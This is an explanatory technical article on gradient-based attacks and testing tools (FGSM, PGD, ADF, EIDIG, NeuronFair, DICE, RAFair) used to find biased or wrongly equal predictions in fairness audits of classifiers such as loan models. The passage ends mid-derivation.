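# Gradient-based attacks on individual fairness: separate objectives for biased predictions and for equal but wrong ones

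## Similar individuals and the four kinds of prediction

Individual fairness requires an automated decision system to give similar people similar decisions. Researchers test for it much as they test for accuracy under attack, by searching for small changes to a person's record that make the system's output go wrong. A gradient-based attack uses the derivatives of the model's error to guide this search. The person running it is usually a developer or an auditor who wants to find failures before applicants encounter them.

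Since 2022, a group around Xuran Li and Peng Wu has combined the two kinds of test. Their attacks use one objective to search for records where a model gives two similar people different predictions, and another to search for records where it gives both people the same wrong prediction.

### One applicant and her counterpart

Suppose a bank has trained a model on its past loans, and a woman applies for a loan. Her record lists her income, her savings, the amount she wants to borrow and her gender. She would repay, so "approve" is the right output. Her similar counterpart is a copy of this record with only the gender changed, to "male". The copy need not describe a real person. If the model outputs "refuse" for her and "approve" for the copy, gender alone caused the difference.

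A record v = (x, a) consists of ordinary features x and sensitive attributes a, such as gender, race or age, that should not change the decision. The model is a classifier f, a function from records to labels, and y is the record's true label. f computes a probability for each label and outputs the most likely one. The loss l(y, f(v)) measures how far the prediction is from the true label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true label. It is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and very large when the model is confident and wrong. The loss gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the record to increase it.

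Take a toy model with four weights:

score = 1.0 · income + 0.8 · savings − 1.2 · amount + 0.4 · (applicant is a man)

The three money features are measured in standard deviations from the average applicant. A logistic function turns the score into a probability of repayment, and a positive score means "approve". With income 0.5, savings 0.2 and amount 0.3, the woman scores 0.30 and her counterpart 0.70, or probabilities of 57% and 67%, so the model approves both. The loss gradient at her record is −0.43 for income, −0.34 for savings and +0.51 for the amount, so the loss rises if she earns less, has less in savings or asks for more.

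### Two attacks on accuracy

The simplest use of that gradient is a single step along its signs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds to the input the perturbation

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ l(y, f(x)))

The attacker chooses ε, the most that any feature may change, and changes each feature by that amount in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.2, the woman's income falls to 0.3, her savings fall to 0 and the amount rises to 0.5. Her score drops to −0.30 and the output changes to "refuse". For a logistic model like this one, no other change within the same limit raises the loss more. For a neural network, the step only approximates the most damaging change, because the gradient varies as the features change.

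Her score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the three weights. Small changes to each feature add up, so the total effect grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this as the reason image classifiers are so easy to fool. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, they raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

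Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a constrained maximisation. Fix a set S of allowed perturbations, then look for the δ in S that makes l(y, f(x + δ)) as large as possible. FGSM is a one-step attempt at this. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated steps of a smaller size α and after each one brings the point back into the allowed set:

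xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ l(y, f(xₜ))) )

The projection Π returns the nearest allowed point. If S lets each feature move by at most ε, Π clips each feature's change to that limit. A search of this kind could get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only first derivatives would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, higher maxima might exist.

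PGD also works on tables of personal data, which have far fewer features than images. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, ran ten steps of it on Adult, a set of US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. They let only six numeric fields change, each by at most 0.3 standard deviations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell by 12.3 points for logistic regression and by 15.5 points for a small neural network. The meaning of this result depends on which fields the attack was allowed to change, and one of the six was age, which most work on individual fairness counts as sensitive.

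Both attacks are white-box because they need the model's gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to estimate the gradient from queries or search without it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It also lists resisting such attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem.

Neither formula includes the counterpart. But applying the woman's FGSM step to him as well lowers his score only to 0.10, which still means "approve", so an attack on her accuracy alone has given the pair different predictions.

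### What makes two people similar

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the definition from which most of this literature starts. Their classifier M maps each person to a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if every two people u and w satisfy

D(M(u), M(w)) ≤ d(u, w)

Here d is the distance between the two people for the task, and D is the distance between their distributions over outcomes. Under this Lipschitz condition, the outputs may not differ by more than the inputs do. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval chances of 60% and 70%, but not 40% and 70%.

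What the condition requires depends on d. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to be public and open to dispute, perhaps imposed by a regulator, and they admitted that in practice it would probably be only society's best current approximation to the truth. Fifteen years later, researchers still have to estimate it. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) describes a way to learn it from data. In tests with a simulated true metric, classifiers that were fair under the learned metric were also fair under the true one. Another weakness is that a model that gives everybody the same distribution satisfies the condition for any d. Dwork and colleagues knew this and left accuracy to a loss function, which the bank minimises subject to the fairness condition.

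*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) requires the same output for any two people who differ only in the sensitive attributes, so it needs no similarity metric. The rule does not cover two women whose incomes differ by a dollar, but it allows no difference in output for the pairs it does cover. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) accordingly presents the Lipschitz condition as a generalisation of it. The rule is easy to test because a tester can run the software on both records and compare the outputs without knowing the right answer. It also exposes unequal treatment that can be hidden by group fairness measures, which compare approval rates between groups. In one example from *Fairness Testing*, a bank treats two races differently but approves them at the same rate, choosing a random 30% of one and the 30% with the most savings of the other.

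The attacks of Li, Wu and their co-authors on tabular data take over this notion of similarity. The similar counterparts of v = (x, a) form the set

I(v) = {(x, a′) : a′ ∈ A}

where A holds every combination of sensitive values, so that v itself belongs to I(v). The set can be large. For Adult, Li, Wu and Su (2022), in *Accurate Fairness*, list two genders, five races and 71 ages, which makes 710 versions of each person.

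This simple definition keeps everything outside a fixed. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) rejects it as too permissive, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. A lender whose model has no race field passes the test, whatever weight the model puts on postcodes. Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon's same-day delivery, where software that did not explicitly consider race kept minority neighbourhoods out of the programme. Counterfactual fairness, a rival definition, holds fixed only the features that the sensitive attribute does not influence, as *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) summarises it. If being a woman has lowered the applicant's income, the bank has to compare her with a counterfactual man who earns more. This requires a causal model of how gender affects income, which somebody has to supply and defend. Copying every other field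 requires no causal model and can show that a model uses the sensitive field directly, but it cannot rule out that the model uses proxies.

Work on "robust fairness" mostly measures whether a model is equally robust for every output class, as in *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), or for every protected group, as in *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020). These measures compare averages over many people, so a model could do well on them even if its output for thousands of individuals depended on their gender.

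### Adding the right answer

Accurate fairness brings the true label into the comparison. By the definition of Li and colleagues, a classifier is accurately fair to a person (x, a) with true label y if every counterpart (x, a′) satisfies

D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K · d((x, a), (x, a′))

where D and d are distances and K is a constant, zero or larger. Set beside Dwork's condition, the true label y stands where the person's own prediction would have been. Two short steps give the consequences.

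1. Put a′ = a. A record is at distance 0 from itself, so D(y, f(x, a)) ≤ 0, and therefore f(x, a) = y.
2. By the triangle inequality, D(f(x, a), f(x, a′)) ≤ D(f(x, a), y) + D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ 0 + K · d((x, a), (x, a′)).

Accurate fairness therefore requires the individual's own prediction to be correct and bounds the gap between it and each counterpart's prediction. (The published proof has an unnecessary factor K in the triangle inequality, but the argument works without it.) The constant classifier no longer satisfies the criterion, since it is wrong about everyone whose label differs from the constant. The converse also holds, because once f(x, a) = y, the bound on the error and the bound on the gap are the same inequality. Accurate fairness is thus equivalent to correctness for the individual plus the Lipschitz condition within I(v).

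For yes-or-no outputs, let D be 0 when the labels match and 1 when they differ. The inequality then allows any prediction for the counterpart wherever K · d is at least 1, so K must be chosen with care. Li, Wu and Su also define accurate parity, a version without slack that requires y = f(x, a) = f(x, a′), and they classify failures using that version.

The newest form of the criterion includes the attack in its definition. For text, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness*, require the error to stay within a fixed tolerance for every counterpart and every permitted change of wording. The predictions for two similar people can then differ by up to twice the tolerance, since they may miss the true label on opposite sides.

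### The fairness confusion matrix

An individual's prediction can be right or wrong, and the individual's counterparts may or may not all get the same prediction. Li, Wu and Su arrange the four combinations in a fairness confusion matrix. The toy model passes through all four as the FGSM step grows, provided the applicant would still repay after the change.

| Cell | Individual's prediction | Counterpart's prediction | Case in the toy model | Accuracy test | Fairness test |
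|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fair | right | same | No step: "approve" for both | pass | pass |
| True biased | right | different | ε = 0.2, man as the individual: "approve" for him, "refuse" for his female copy | pass | fail |
| False biased | wrong | different | ε = 0.2, woman as the individual: "refuse" for her, "approve" for her male copy | fail | fail |
| False fair | wrong | same | ε = 0.25: "refuse" for both | fail | pass |

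In the 2026 paper true biased becomes "robust biased", false biased "unrobust biased" and false fair "unrobust fair".

At ε = 0.2, the true biased case and the false biased case are the same pair of outputs. The pair counts as true biased if an auditor starts from the man's record and false biased if the auditor starts from the woman's. With more than two possible labels, false biased also covers pairs that get two different wrong answers. Even when a person has hundreds of counterparts, one differing prediction is enough to make the case biased. Adding a sensitive attribute to the list can therefore raise the share of biased cases but cannot lower it.

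An accuracy test misses the true biased case. The man would repay and the model outputs "approve", so the prediction counts as correct, and the test never runs the female copy, whose prediction differs. A fairness test misses the false fair case, in which a good applicant and her copy are both refused, because it only checks whether the outputs match. *RobustFair* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attack that searches for wrong predictions therefore overlooks true biased cases, while one that searches for unequal predictions overlooks false fair ones. The paper adds that a model with identical predictions for everybody would satisfy any fairness criterion and be useless.

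Neither true biased nor false fair predictions are rare, even in data that nobody has attacked. Li, Wu and Su measured ordinary neural networks, before any training for accurate fairness, on Adult, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and COMPAS (records for predicting reoffending). Averaged over the three datasets, accuracy was 87.1%, made up of 82.7% true fair and 4.4% true biased predictions. The remaining predictions were 10.5% false fair and 2.4% false biased. Nearly two-thirds of the biased predictions were therefore correct, and about four-fifths of the wrong predictions were fair, meaning that the model would have made the same mistake whatever the person's gender, race or age.

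The proportions were quite different on booking data from the Chinese travel site Ctrip, where the task was to predict the type of room service and six of the customer's consumption habits were treated as sensitive attributes. Two networks had almost the same accuracy, 66.4% and 66.6%, but their true fair shares were 41% and 28%. The second share varied too much between runs (by 14.5 points either way) to rank the two networks with confidence. Both shares are far below the networks' accuracy, and the difference consists entirely of true biased predictions.

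### The label that both must match

A counterpart has no observed outcome. Nobody ever lent money to the male copy, so nobody knows whether he would have repaid. Accurate fairness assumes that the copy should have the same label as the individual. Li, Wu and Su state this assumption when they derive results about groups, and the 2026 paper lists it as its first premise, calling it "label invariance" under edits that preserve meaning.

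This assumption is reasonable for gender in a loan application, as long as gender makes no difference to repayment when income, savings and the other attributes are equal. It is harder to justify for age. Changing a 50-year-old with a doctorate into a 17-year-old with a doctorate produces a record that describes hardly anyone, so it is unclear what its true label could be. The assumption is even harder to justify for the Ctrip attributes, which include the average star level of the hotels a customer has booked. That level may well be related to which service the customer wants, so some of the bias in those figures could come from a model responding to a relevant fact.

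Even the individual's own label may be wrong. Li, Wu and Su note in their introduction that past practice may have biased the recorded labels towards privileged applicants, in which case accurate predictions reproduce the bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a profitable credit model that denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data encode redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. Outside lending, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists arrest data that reflect where the police patrol and medical records that miss illnesses in people with poor access to care. Where no true outcome exists, developers often train on past human judgements, such as hiring decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that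 models can amplify the bias in these judgements as well as inherit it.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of label bias in lending. Under historical bias, the label is correct, but discrimination has left some people less able to repay. Under measurement bias, the label is wrong about the person, which directly distorts the fairness confusion matrix. Suppose a loan officer once refused the woman although she would have repaid, and the bank stored "refuse" as her label. A model that outputs "refuse" for both her and her copy then counts as true fair, while a model that outputs "approve" for both counts as false fair, and an attack would report it as a failure.

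The data can make accurate parity impossible to satisfy. Suppose the officer refused the woman and approved a real man with the same finances. Her label then requires the classifier to refuse both of them, while his requires it to approve both. Such a contradiction is useful evidence that the problem lies in the labels, though exact matches will be rare in data with fields as fine-grained as income.

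The objection affects some of the four cells more than others. Whether two predictions differ does not depend on y, so a biased pair stays biased under any label, and a bad label can only move it between true biased and false biased. In a false fair case, however, the two predictions agree, and the recorded label is the only evidence that they are wrong.

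## Attacks that look only for unequal treatment

The simplest objective for an attack on individual fairness leaves out the true label. The attacker looks for a change δ to the ordinary features after which the model gives two similar people different predictions:

f(x + δ, a) ≠ f(x + δ, a′)

Both records receive the same δ, so they still differ only in the sensitive attributes. Software engineers call a record that meets this condition for some a′ an individual discriminatory instance, and call the search for such records fairness testing.

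In the toy loan model, the man's score is always 0.4 above the woman's. The predictions therefore differ only when her score lies between −0.4 and 0, so a fairness test has to find records in that narrow band. Themis, built by Galhotra and colleagues, draws records at random and checks each one. AEQUITAS, from 2018, also starts at random but then searches around the instances it has found. Neither uses the model's gradient, which would show the direction of the band.

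### The Adversarial Discrimination Finder

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) brought gradients into the search with the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF). ADF searches many parts of the data for discriminatory instances in a global phase, then searches around each one found for more in a local phase. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended ADF from tables to text.

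The starting records, or seeds, come from the dataset. ADF groups similar records with the k-means clustering algorithm and takes a seed from each cluster in turn, so that the search does not begin with a thousand near-identical people. The usual number of clusters is four, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*. For each seed x, the global phase then repeats these steps up to ten times:

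1. Run the model on every copy of x with other sensitive values. If any copy gets a different label, store x and go on to the next seed.
2. Otherwise, pick the copy x′ whose output for the label y differs most from the output for x.
3. Compute the loss gradients g at x and g′ at x′, both for the label y.
4. Move each non-sensitive attribute i on which the two gradients have the same sign, and leave the others alone.
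5. Clip any value that has left its permitted range.

The rule in step 4 is

dirᵢ = sign(gᵢ) if sign(gᵢ) = sign(g′ᵢ), and 0 otherwise

and the new record is x + s · dir. ADF first sorts numerical attributes into bins, and the step size s is 1, so each chosen attribute moves by one category.

Zhang and colleagues justify the rule by saying that the difference between the two gradients is zero where their signs agree, so a move there could enlarge the gap between the outputs. But two gradients can agree in sign and still differ in size. The toy model suggests a simpler reason why the rule works. The signs agree on all three of its money features, so ADF moves in the same direction as the FGSM step. That step gave the pair different predictions without widening the gap of 0.4, because the woman started closer to the decision boundary and crossed it first.

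Zhang and colleagues found 18% to 22% more discriminatory texts, depending on the underlying attack, when they used the gradients of both records than when they attacked one record and checked its copies afterwards. They tested this on text classifiers, and explain that two records lying close together tend to cross the boundary in the same step. This also happens in the toy model if the step is too long. With a step of 0.25 instead of 0.2, the bank refuses both applicants.

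### What the label does inside ADF

ADF's loss includes the label y, which Zhang and colleagues define as the seed's true label. The check in step 1 doesn't use y, so y affects where the search goes but not what counts as a success.

Using the true label y can even send the search in the wrong direction. The toy model refuses another woman who would repay, giving her a score of −0.50. Her male copy scores −0.10 and is also refused. A small rise in income would lift him over the threshold but leave her below it. However, the loss for the label "approve" grows as the scores fall, so the rule as written lowers her income and moves both records further from the boundary. Replacing y with the model's own prediction reverses the direction, and the search then needs no true labels.

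### A worked example and the local phase

Zhang and colleagues trace one search on the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The model gives the same label to the seed and to a copy that differs only in gender. One step changes five other fields, and the resulting pair gets two different labels. Weekly working hours go from 40 to 41. Clipping changes the country of birth from 100, the code for a missing value, to 39, the highest code it allows.

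Countries have no natural order, so the second change, from one country code to the next, is not a small change to the person. Clipping keeps each field within its range but does not ensure that the combination describes a plausible person. The pair still proves that gender can change the model's output, though perhaps only for a kind of applicant that never occurs in practice.

The local phase starts from such a pair and tries to keep it split. It therefore prefers the attributes that affect the output least. ADF adds the absolute gradients of the two records, takes the reciprocal for each non-sensitive attribute, and scales the results into probabilities:

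pᵢ ∝ 1 / (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|)

ADF draws one attribute with these probabilities, moves it one unit up or down at random, and repeats the check. In the Adult example, working hours had a 61% probability of being drawn. ADF drew it, changed the value from 41 back to 40, and found its next discriminatory instance.

In the toy model, after a step of 0.2, the woman scores −0.30 and her male copy scores 0.10. Changing savings by 0.1 moves both scores by 0.08, which is too little to give them the same decision. The same change in the loan amount moves both scores by 0.12, which is enough to turn his approval into a refusal. The formula therefore picks savings most often, with a probability of 41%, and the loan amount least often, with a probability of 27%.

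Most of the instances come from this second phase. For gender on Adult, Zhang and colleagues report that ADF found a discriminatory instance from 334 of 1,000 seeds in the global phase, while AEQUITAS found 37. After up to 1,000 local trials around each one, ADF had 47,644 distinct instances and AEQUITAS had 2,930. ADF's total amounts to roughly 140 similar instances for every successful seed. The totals are useful for comparing search tools under equal settings, but they are a poor measure of how many separate faults a model has and do not estimate how many real applicants it would treat unequally.

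### Faster searches and biased neurons

EIDIG, which Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, introduced, keeps the two phases and makes the gradients cheaper and steadier. As Wang and colleagues describe it, EIDIG makes three changes:

- It differentiates the model's output instead of the loss, which saves a step of computation. It moves the pair so as to lower the model's confidence in the label it gives them.
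- In the global phase it adds momentum. Each new gradient joins half of the accumulated earlier ones, which helps the search through flat regions and out of local optima.
- In the local phase it computes the attribute probabilities once and reuses them for five steps, since small moves hardly change them.

In its original evaluation, EIDIG found 19.11% more discriminatory instances than the previous best method and was 121.49% faster, or about 2.2 times as fast. The gain in speed looks better supported than the gain in instances found. Wang and colleagues, in work on a version that estimates gradients from outputs alone, compared the tools on seven datasets and found no statistically significant difference between ADF and EIDIG in the number of instances.

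Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, improved the seeds without changing either phase. They train a second model on data with altered sensitive attributes, for example with men and women swapped. Records on which the two models disagree are likely to be discriminatory already, so the method checks those first and draws varied seeds from the ones that are. With these seeds, the existing tools found 3,038 discriminatory instances on average, up from 1,803.

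*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its gradient from inside the network. Zheng and colleagues argue that gradients taken from the final output can vanish, leaving the search without a direction. They run pairs of similar counterparts through the network and record each neuron's average absolute difference in activation. They choose the layer with the largest differences overall and call the neurons above a threshold in that layer biased. On Adult, about a third of the neurons in the chosen layer exceeded the threshold. Setting such neurons to zero made the model discriminate less, which is some evidence that these neurons help cause the discrimination.

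The search then maximises a quantity that resembles cross-entropy but compares the activations of the two records:

J = −Σₖ f ᵏ(x′) · log f ᵏ(x)

Here f ᵏ is the activation of neuron k, and the sum covers the biased neurons plus a random 5% of the layer to vary the search. The objective does not use the true label. NeuronFair also drops ADF's rule about matching signs and instead follows the sign of the two gradients' sum, so an attribute with conflicting gradients moves in the direction of the larger one.

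For gender on the Adult dataset, Zheng and colleagues counted 122,370 discriminatory instances found by NeuronFair, 57,386 by EIDIG and 33,365 by ADF. On COMPAS, NeuronFair found fewer than either of the other two. Zheng and colleagues suspect the cause is the encoding, which spreads each COMPAS record over 400 mostly empty columns.

NeuronFair also works on photographs, which have no gender field to edit. Zheng and colleagues train a classifier to recognise gender from the face, then use FGSM to change the image until the classifier's prediction flips. The altered image serves as the counterpart. It is doubtful that people would see a different gender in it, so the evidence from images is weaker than the evidence from tabular data.

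### Measuring discrimination in bits

ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair treat discrimination as a yes-or-no matter. A person with one deviant copy out of 16 counts the same as a person whose 16 versions all get different scores. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the yes or no with an amount. Their tool, DICE, runs the model on all m versions of a person and groups the versions whose output scores are approximately equal. If there are k groups of sizes n₁ to nₖ, the model has used this much information about the sensitive attributes:

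- by min-entropy, log₂ k bits
- by Shannon entropy, log₂ m − Σⱼ (nⱼ/m) · log₂ nⱼ bits

Suppose two genders, two races and four age bands give 16 versions. Both measures are 0 bits if all the versions get the same score and 4 bits if they all get different scores. If the versions split by score into four groups of four, both measures are 2 bits, but groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 2.3 bits by min-entropy and 1.9 by Shannon entropy. Monjezi and colleagues tend to prefer min-entropy here, because the second pattern is subtler and depends on combinations of attributes. A developer who cares more about how evenly the versions split would prefer Shannon entropy.

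The amount also helps the search, because the number of groups can rise step by step, whereas a yes-or-no test gives no feedback until two paired inputs get different predictions. DICE tries to increase the number of groups in its global phase. On Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, DICE generated 79,000 discriminatory instances in 15 minutes, against 21,600 for NeuronFair and 18,200 for ADF. After an hour on the same dataset with all the sensitive attributes, it had 230,593 test cases. Only six of them reached the maximum of 5.3 bits, so a developer can start with those.

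A high value in bits doesn't necessarily mean that any decision differs. DICE groups scores, so the toy model's scores of 57% for the woman and 67% for her copy could fall into separate groups even though the bank approves both. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) extends this approach with "k-discrimination", searching for people whose versions fall into meaningfully separated groups of outcomes. Like DICE, it is meant to rank the hundreds of thousands of instances that existing tools produce.

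### Comparing gradients without a search

Changing the gender field and nothing else cannot reveal that a model infers gender from other fields. Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, test for this without building any pairs. Besides the model under test, they train an auxiliary model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features. If a small change to a record makes it look more like a man's to the auxiliary model, a fair model's output should stay the same. For a single sensitive attribute c, this amounts to requiring

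|∇f · ∇h| / ‖∇h‖² ≤ δ

where f is the model under test, h the auxiliary model and δ a tolerance that the tester has to choose. The left side estimates how fast the prediction changes with c. In a second version, Castiglione and colleagues scale both gradients to length one, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them.

Suppose the bank deletes the gender field from the toy model. Every pair of similar counterparts now gets the same output, so ADF finds no unequal treatment. If men in the data earn more and the auxiliary model predicts gender from income alone, the cosine is 0.57, and fAux flags the model at any tolerance below that. This may not be a fault, since income also bears on repayment. Under the definition in *fAux*, features that gender has influenced must not affect the outcome, so the answer depends on whether gender influenced income, the same causal question that separates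 counterfactual fairness from simple copying.

fAux needs the sensitive attribute of each person in its training data, but no true outcomes. It computes one comparison of gradients per record, so it gives a verdict about that record's immediate neighbourhood. It does not produce a pair that an auditor could show to the bank.

### Newer searches and fairer models

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) also uses the links between sensitive and ordinary features, but it uses them to guide the search. Its framework, CausalFT, builds a causal graph from the training data. Among the ordinary features on a causal path from the sensitive feature to the label, it picks the one that the sensitive feature affects most strongly. For age on Adult, marital status is one candidate. An existing test generator then treats both features as sensitive and alters only the rest. This improved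 the generator in 1,209 of 1,296 combinations (93%) of dataset, model, generator and metric.

Part of that gain may come from the definition. CausalFT accepts pairs that differ in both age and marital status, such as a single 25-year-old and a married 50-year-old, a pair ADF would not count. A model that gives different predictions for these two people may be responding to marital status alone.

The searches described so far were mostly shown to work on models that nobody had tried to make fair. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested them on repaired models. In its most striking example, NeuronFair took 3,324 seconds to find 148 instances in a COMPAS network repaired with a method called Faire. The dataset explains much of this small number, since NeuronFair found only 117 on average in the unrepaired network. Networks trained on additional copies of each record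 with the sensitive attributes flipped give stronger evidence of how repair affects the searches. The table gives averages over five datasets, with rounded counts.

| Search | Instances, ordinary networks | Seconds | Instances, networks trained on flipped copies | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | 147,000 | 40,573 | 980 | 11,815 |
| EIDIG | 151,000 | 11,457 | 840 | 2,716 |
| NeuronFair | 139,000 | 33,528 | 2,010 | 13,716 |
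| GRFT | 306,000 | 68 | 7,220 | 50 |

GRFT, the tool that Quan and colleagues propose, uses no gradients. Its global phase is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of 100 variants of each seed, favours those whose outputs differ most from their copies' outputs, and recombines and mutates them. Its local phase changes random attributes by one unit.

The design follows from an experiment with a fixed budget of 100,000 local trials. ADF found 17,694 instances in total when it ran 1,000 trials around each of 100 instances from the global phase, and 27,525 when it ran 200 trials around each of 500. EIDIG and NeuronFair improved in the same way, so the number of starting points was the limiting factor. On the networks trained on flipped copies, the gradient searches got only about 60 to 110 starting points from 1,000 seeds. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer models may have smoother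 gradients, which guide the search less well.

The comparison somewhat favors GRFT. The gradient tools stop at the first instance they find from each seed, while GRFT can collect many. GRFT also runs all its seeds in one batch, which accounts for part of its speed. Even so, EIDIG found nearly twice as many instances as GRFT in the ordinary network on the Bank Marketing data. Quan and colleagues also left DICE out of the main comparison because it took more than four times as long to find slightly more instances. That is hard to reconcile with DICE's lead in its inventors' 15-minute trial, though the two teams set different budgets. Auditors should therefore be aware that a low count from a gradient search may be due to the search as much as to the model.

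### What the missing label costs

A test that only compares two outputs with each other cannot tell a true biased case from a false biased one. For the toy pair that the FGSM step splits, ADF reports only that the bank refuses the woman and approves her male copy. If both would repay, the refusal is wrong and the bank should raise her score. If both would default, the approval is wrong and the bank should lower his.

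ADF does not report false fair cases, which made up most of the wrong predictions that Li, Wu and Su counted, because its check finds no difference and it continues searching. In an extreme example from the experiments of Quan and colleagues, one repair method left the networks for German Credit and COMPAS giving the same output for every input. Every mistake these networks made was therefore false fair, and all six tools in the comparison found zero discriminatory instances in them.

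There are still good reasons to leave out the label. For gender on Adult, ADF generated 259,227 distinct records of invented people, whose incomes nobody has observed. An attack that uses labels must assume that the seed's label still holds after the changes, which is hard to believe once a search has moved several fields by whole categories. Checking whether two outputs differ requires only two runs of the model. A bank can run this check on loans it granted last week, years before anyone knows who will repay, and an employer can run it on a hiring model whose "right" answers are disputed.

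## Setting up the three attack objectives and their gradient directions

An attacker who knows the true label can choose which of two similar people the model should misclassify. *The Double-Edged Sword of Input Perturbations to Robust Accurate Fairness* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called RAFair that offers this choice, with one mode for each failure in the fairness confusion matrix: true biased, false biased and false fair. Its rules for changing a record are taken, nearly unchanged, from the group's earlier attack, RobustFair.

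### Robust accurate fairness

RAFair searches for violations of a property that Li and colleagues call robust accurate fairness. Let Δ be the set of allowed perturbations. A classifier f has the property for a person v with true label y if every δ in Δ and every counterpart v′ in I(v + δ) satisfy

D(y, f(v′)) ≤ K · d(v + δ, v′)

This is accurate fairness with the changed record v + δ in place of the original. The inequality still requires the individual's own prediction to be right and limits the gap between that prediction and each counterpart's, but now under every allowed change. The first requirement alone is the usual definition of robustness for accuracy. The label y stays fixed, on the assumption that no allowed change alters the right answer.

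In the strict version, without slack, the model has to output y for every record that combines an allowed change with any set of sensitive values. The toy loan model shows how much harder this is than staying accurate. The weights of its three money features add up to 3.0 in absolute value, so changing each feature by at most ε can lower a score by up to 3ε. The man starts at 0.70 and keeps his approval for any ε up to 0.23, but his female copy starts at 0.30 and loses hers at ε = 0.1. Robust accurate fairness fails at 0.1 for both of them, because the least secure member of I(v) sets the limit for the whole set.

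The constant K is as hard to choose here as in the original criterion. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, propose setting K to the 95th percentile of the ratio of D to d across pairs of attacked records from a validation set. They also cap the permitted error at a fixed tolerance. Without this cap, about 95% of those pairs would pass by construction, however bad the model was. They rename the criterion "robust individual fairness", but the RAFair paper uses that term for a weaker property, that predictions for similar people stay equal under attack.

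### What the three problems leave out

RAFair starts from three maximisation problems, all over the perturbations δ in Δ:

- False biased: maximise D(y, f(v + δ)).
- True biased: maximise D(y, f(v′)) for a counterpart v′ in I(v + δ) other than v + δ itself.
- False fair: maximise D(y, f(v′)) for every v′ in I(v + δ).

Li and colleagues then replace the distance D with the loss l, because a predicted label jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient.

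The false biased problem maximises the loss instead of D and does not involve the counterpart. It is the same constrained maximisation that Mądry and colleagues use to attack accuracy. Its solution makes the individual's prediction wrong if any allowed change can, but it may also make the counterpart's prediction wrong. In the loan model, such an attack on the woman gave a false biased pair at ε = 0.2 but a false fair pair at ε = 0.25.

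The true biased problem has the matching gap, because it attacks accuracy on the counterpart and has no term that keeps the individual's prediction right. In both problems, the prediction that is not under attack stays right only because of which features the algorithm perturbs.

In the false fair problem, "for every v′" describes a separate maximisation for each counterpart. One δ will rarely solve all of them at once, so the attacker has to combine the losses. Summing them is the obvious choice, and Li and colleagues had already summed the loss over all of I(v) in *Accurate Fairness*, where they trained a model to minimise that sum. In an attack, though, one very large loss could make the sum large while every other prediction was still right. Maximising the smallest loss in the set would fit the definition better, since a false fair result needs every prediction to be wrong.

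With two possible labels, a prediction is wrong roughly when its cross-entropy loss exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), because the true label then has a probability below one half. This gives each attack a precise loss threshold to target.

| Target | Individual's loss | Counterparts' losses |
|---|---|---|
| True biased | below 0.69 | above 0.69 for at least one |
| False biased | above 0.69 | below 0.69 for at least one |
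| False fair | above 0.69 | above 0.69 for all |

None of the three maximisations contains these thresholds, so an attacker who pushes the losses up or down has to run the model on the changed records to learn which cell they are in. With three or more labels, even two high losses do not guarantee a false fair result, because the model might give the two people different wrong labels.

### From two gradients to a direction

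Suppose the attacker changes each ordinary feature i by a small amount δᵢ, in the individual's record and in the counterpart's. If the derivatives of the loss exist and are continuous near both records, the two losses change by approximately

Δl(v) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Δl(v′) ≈ Σᵢ g′ᵢ δᵢ

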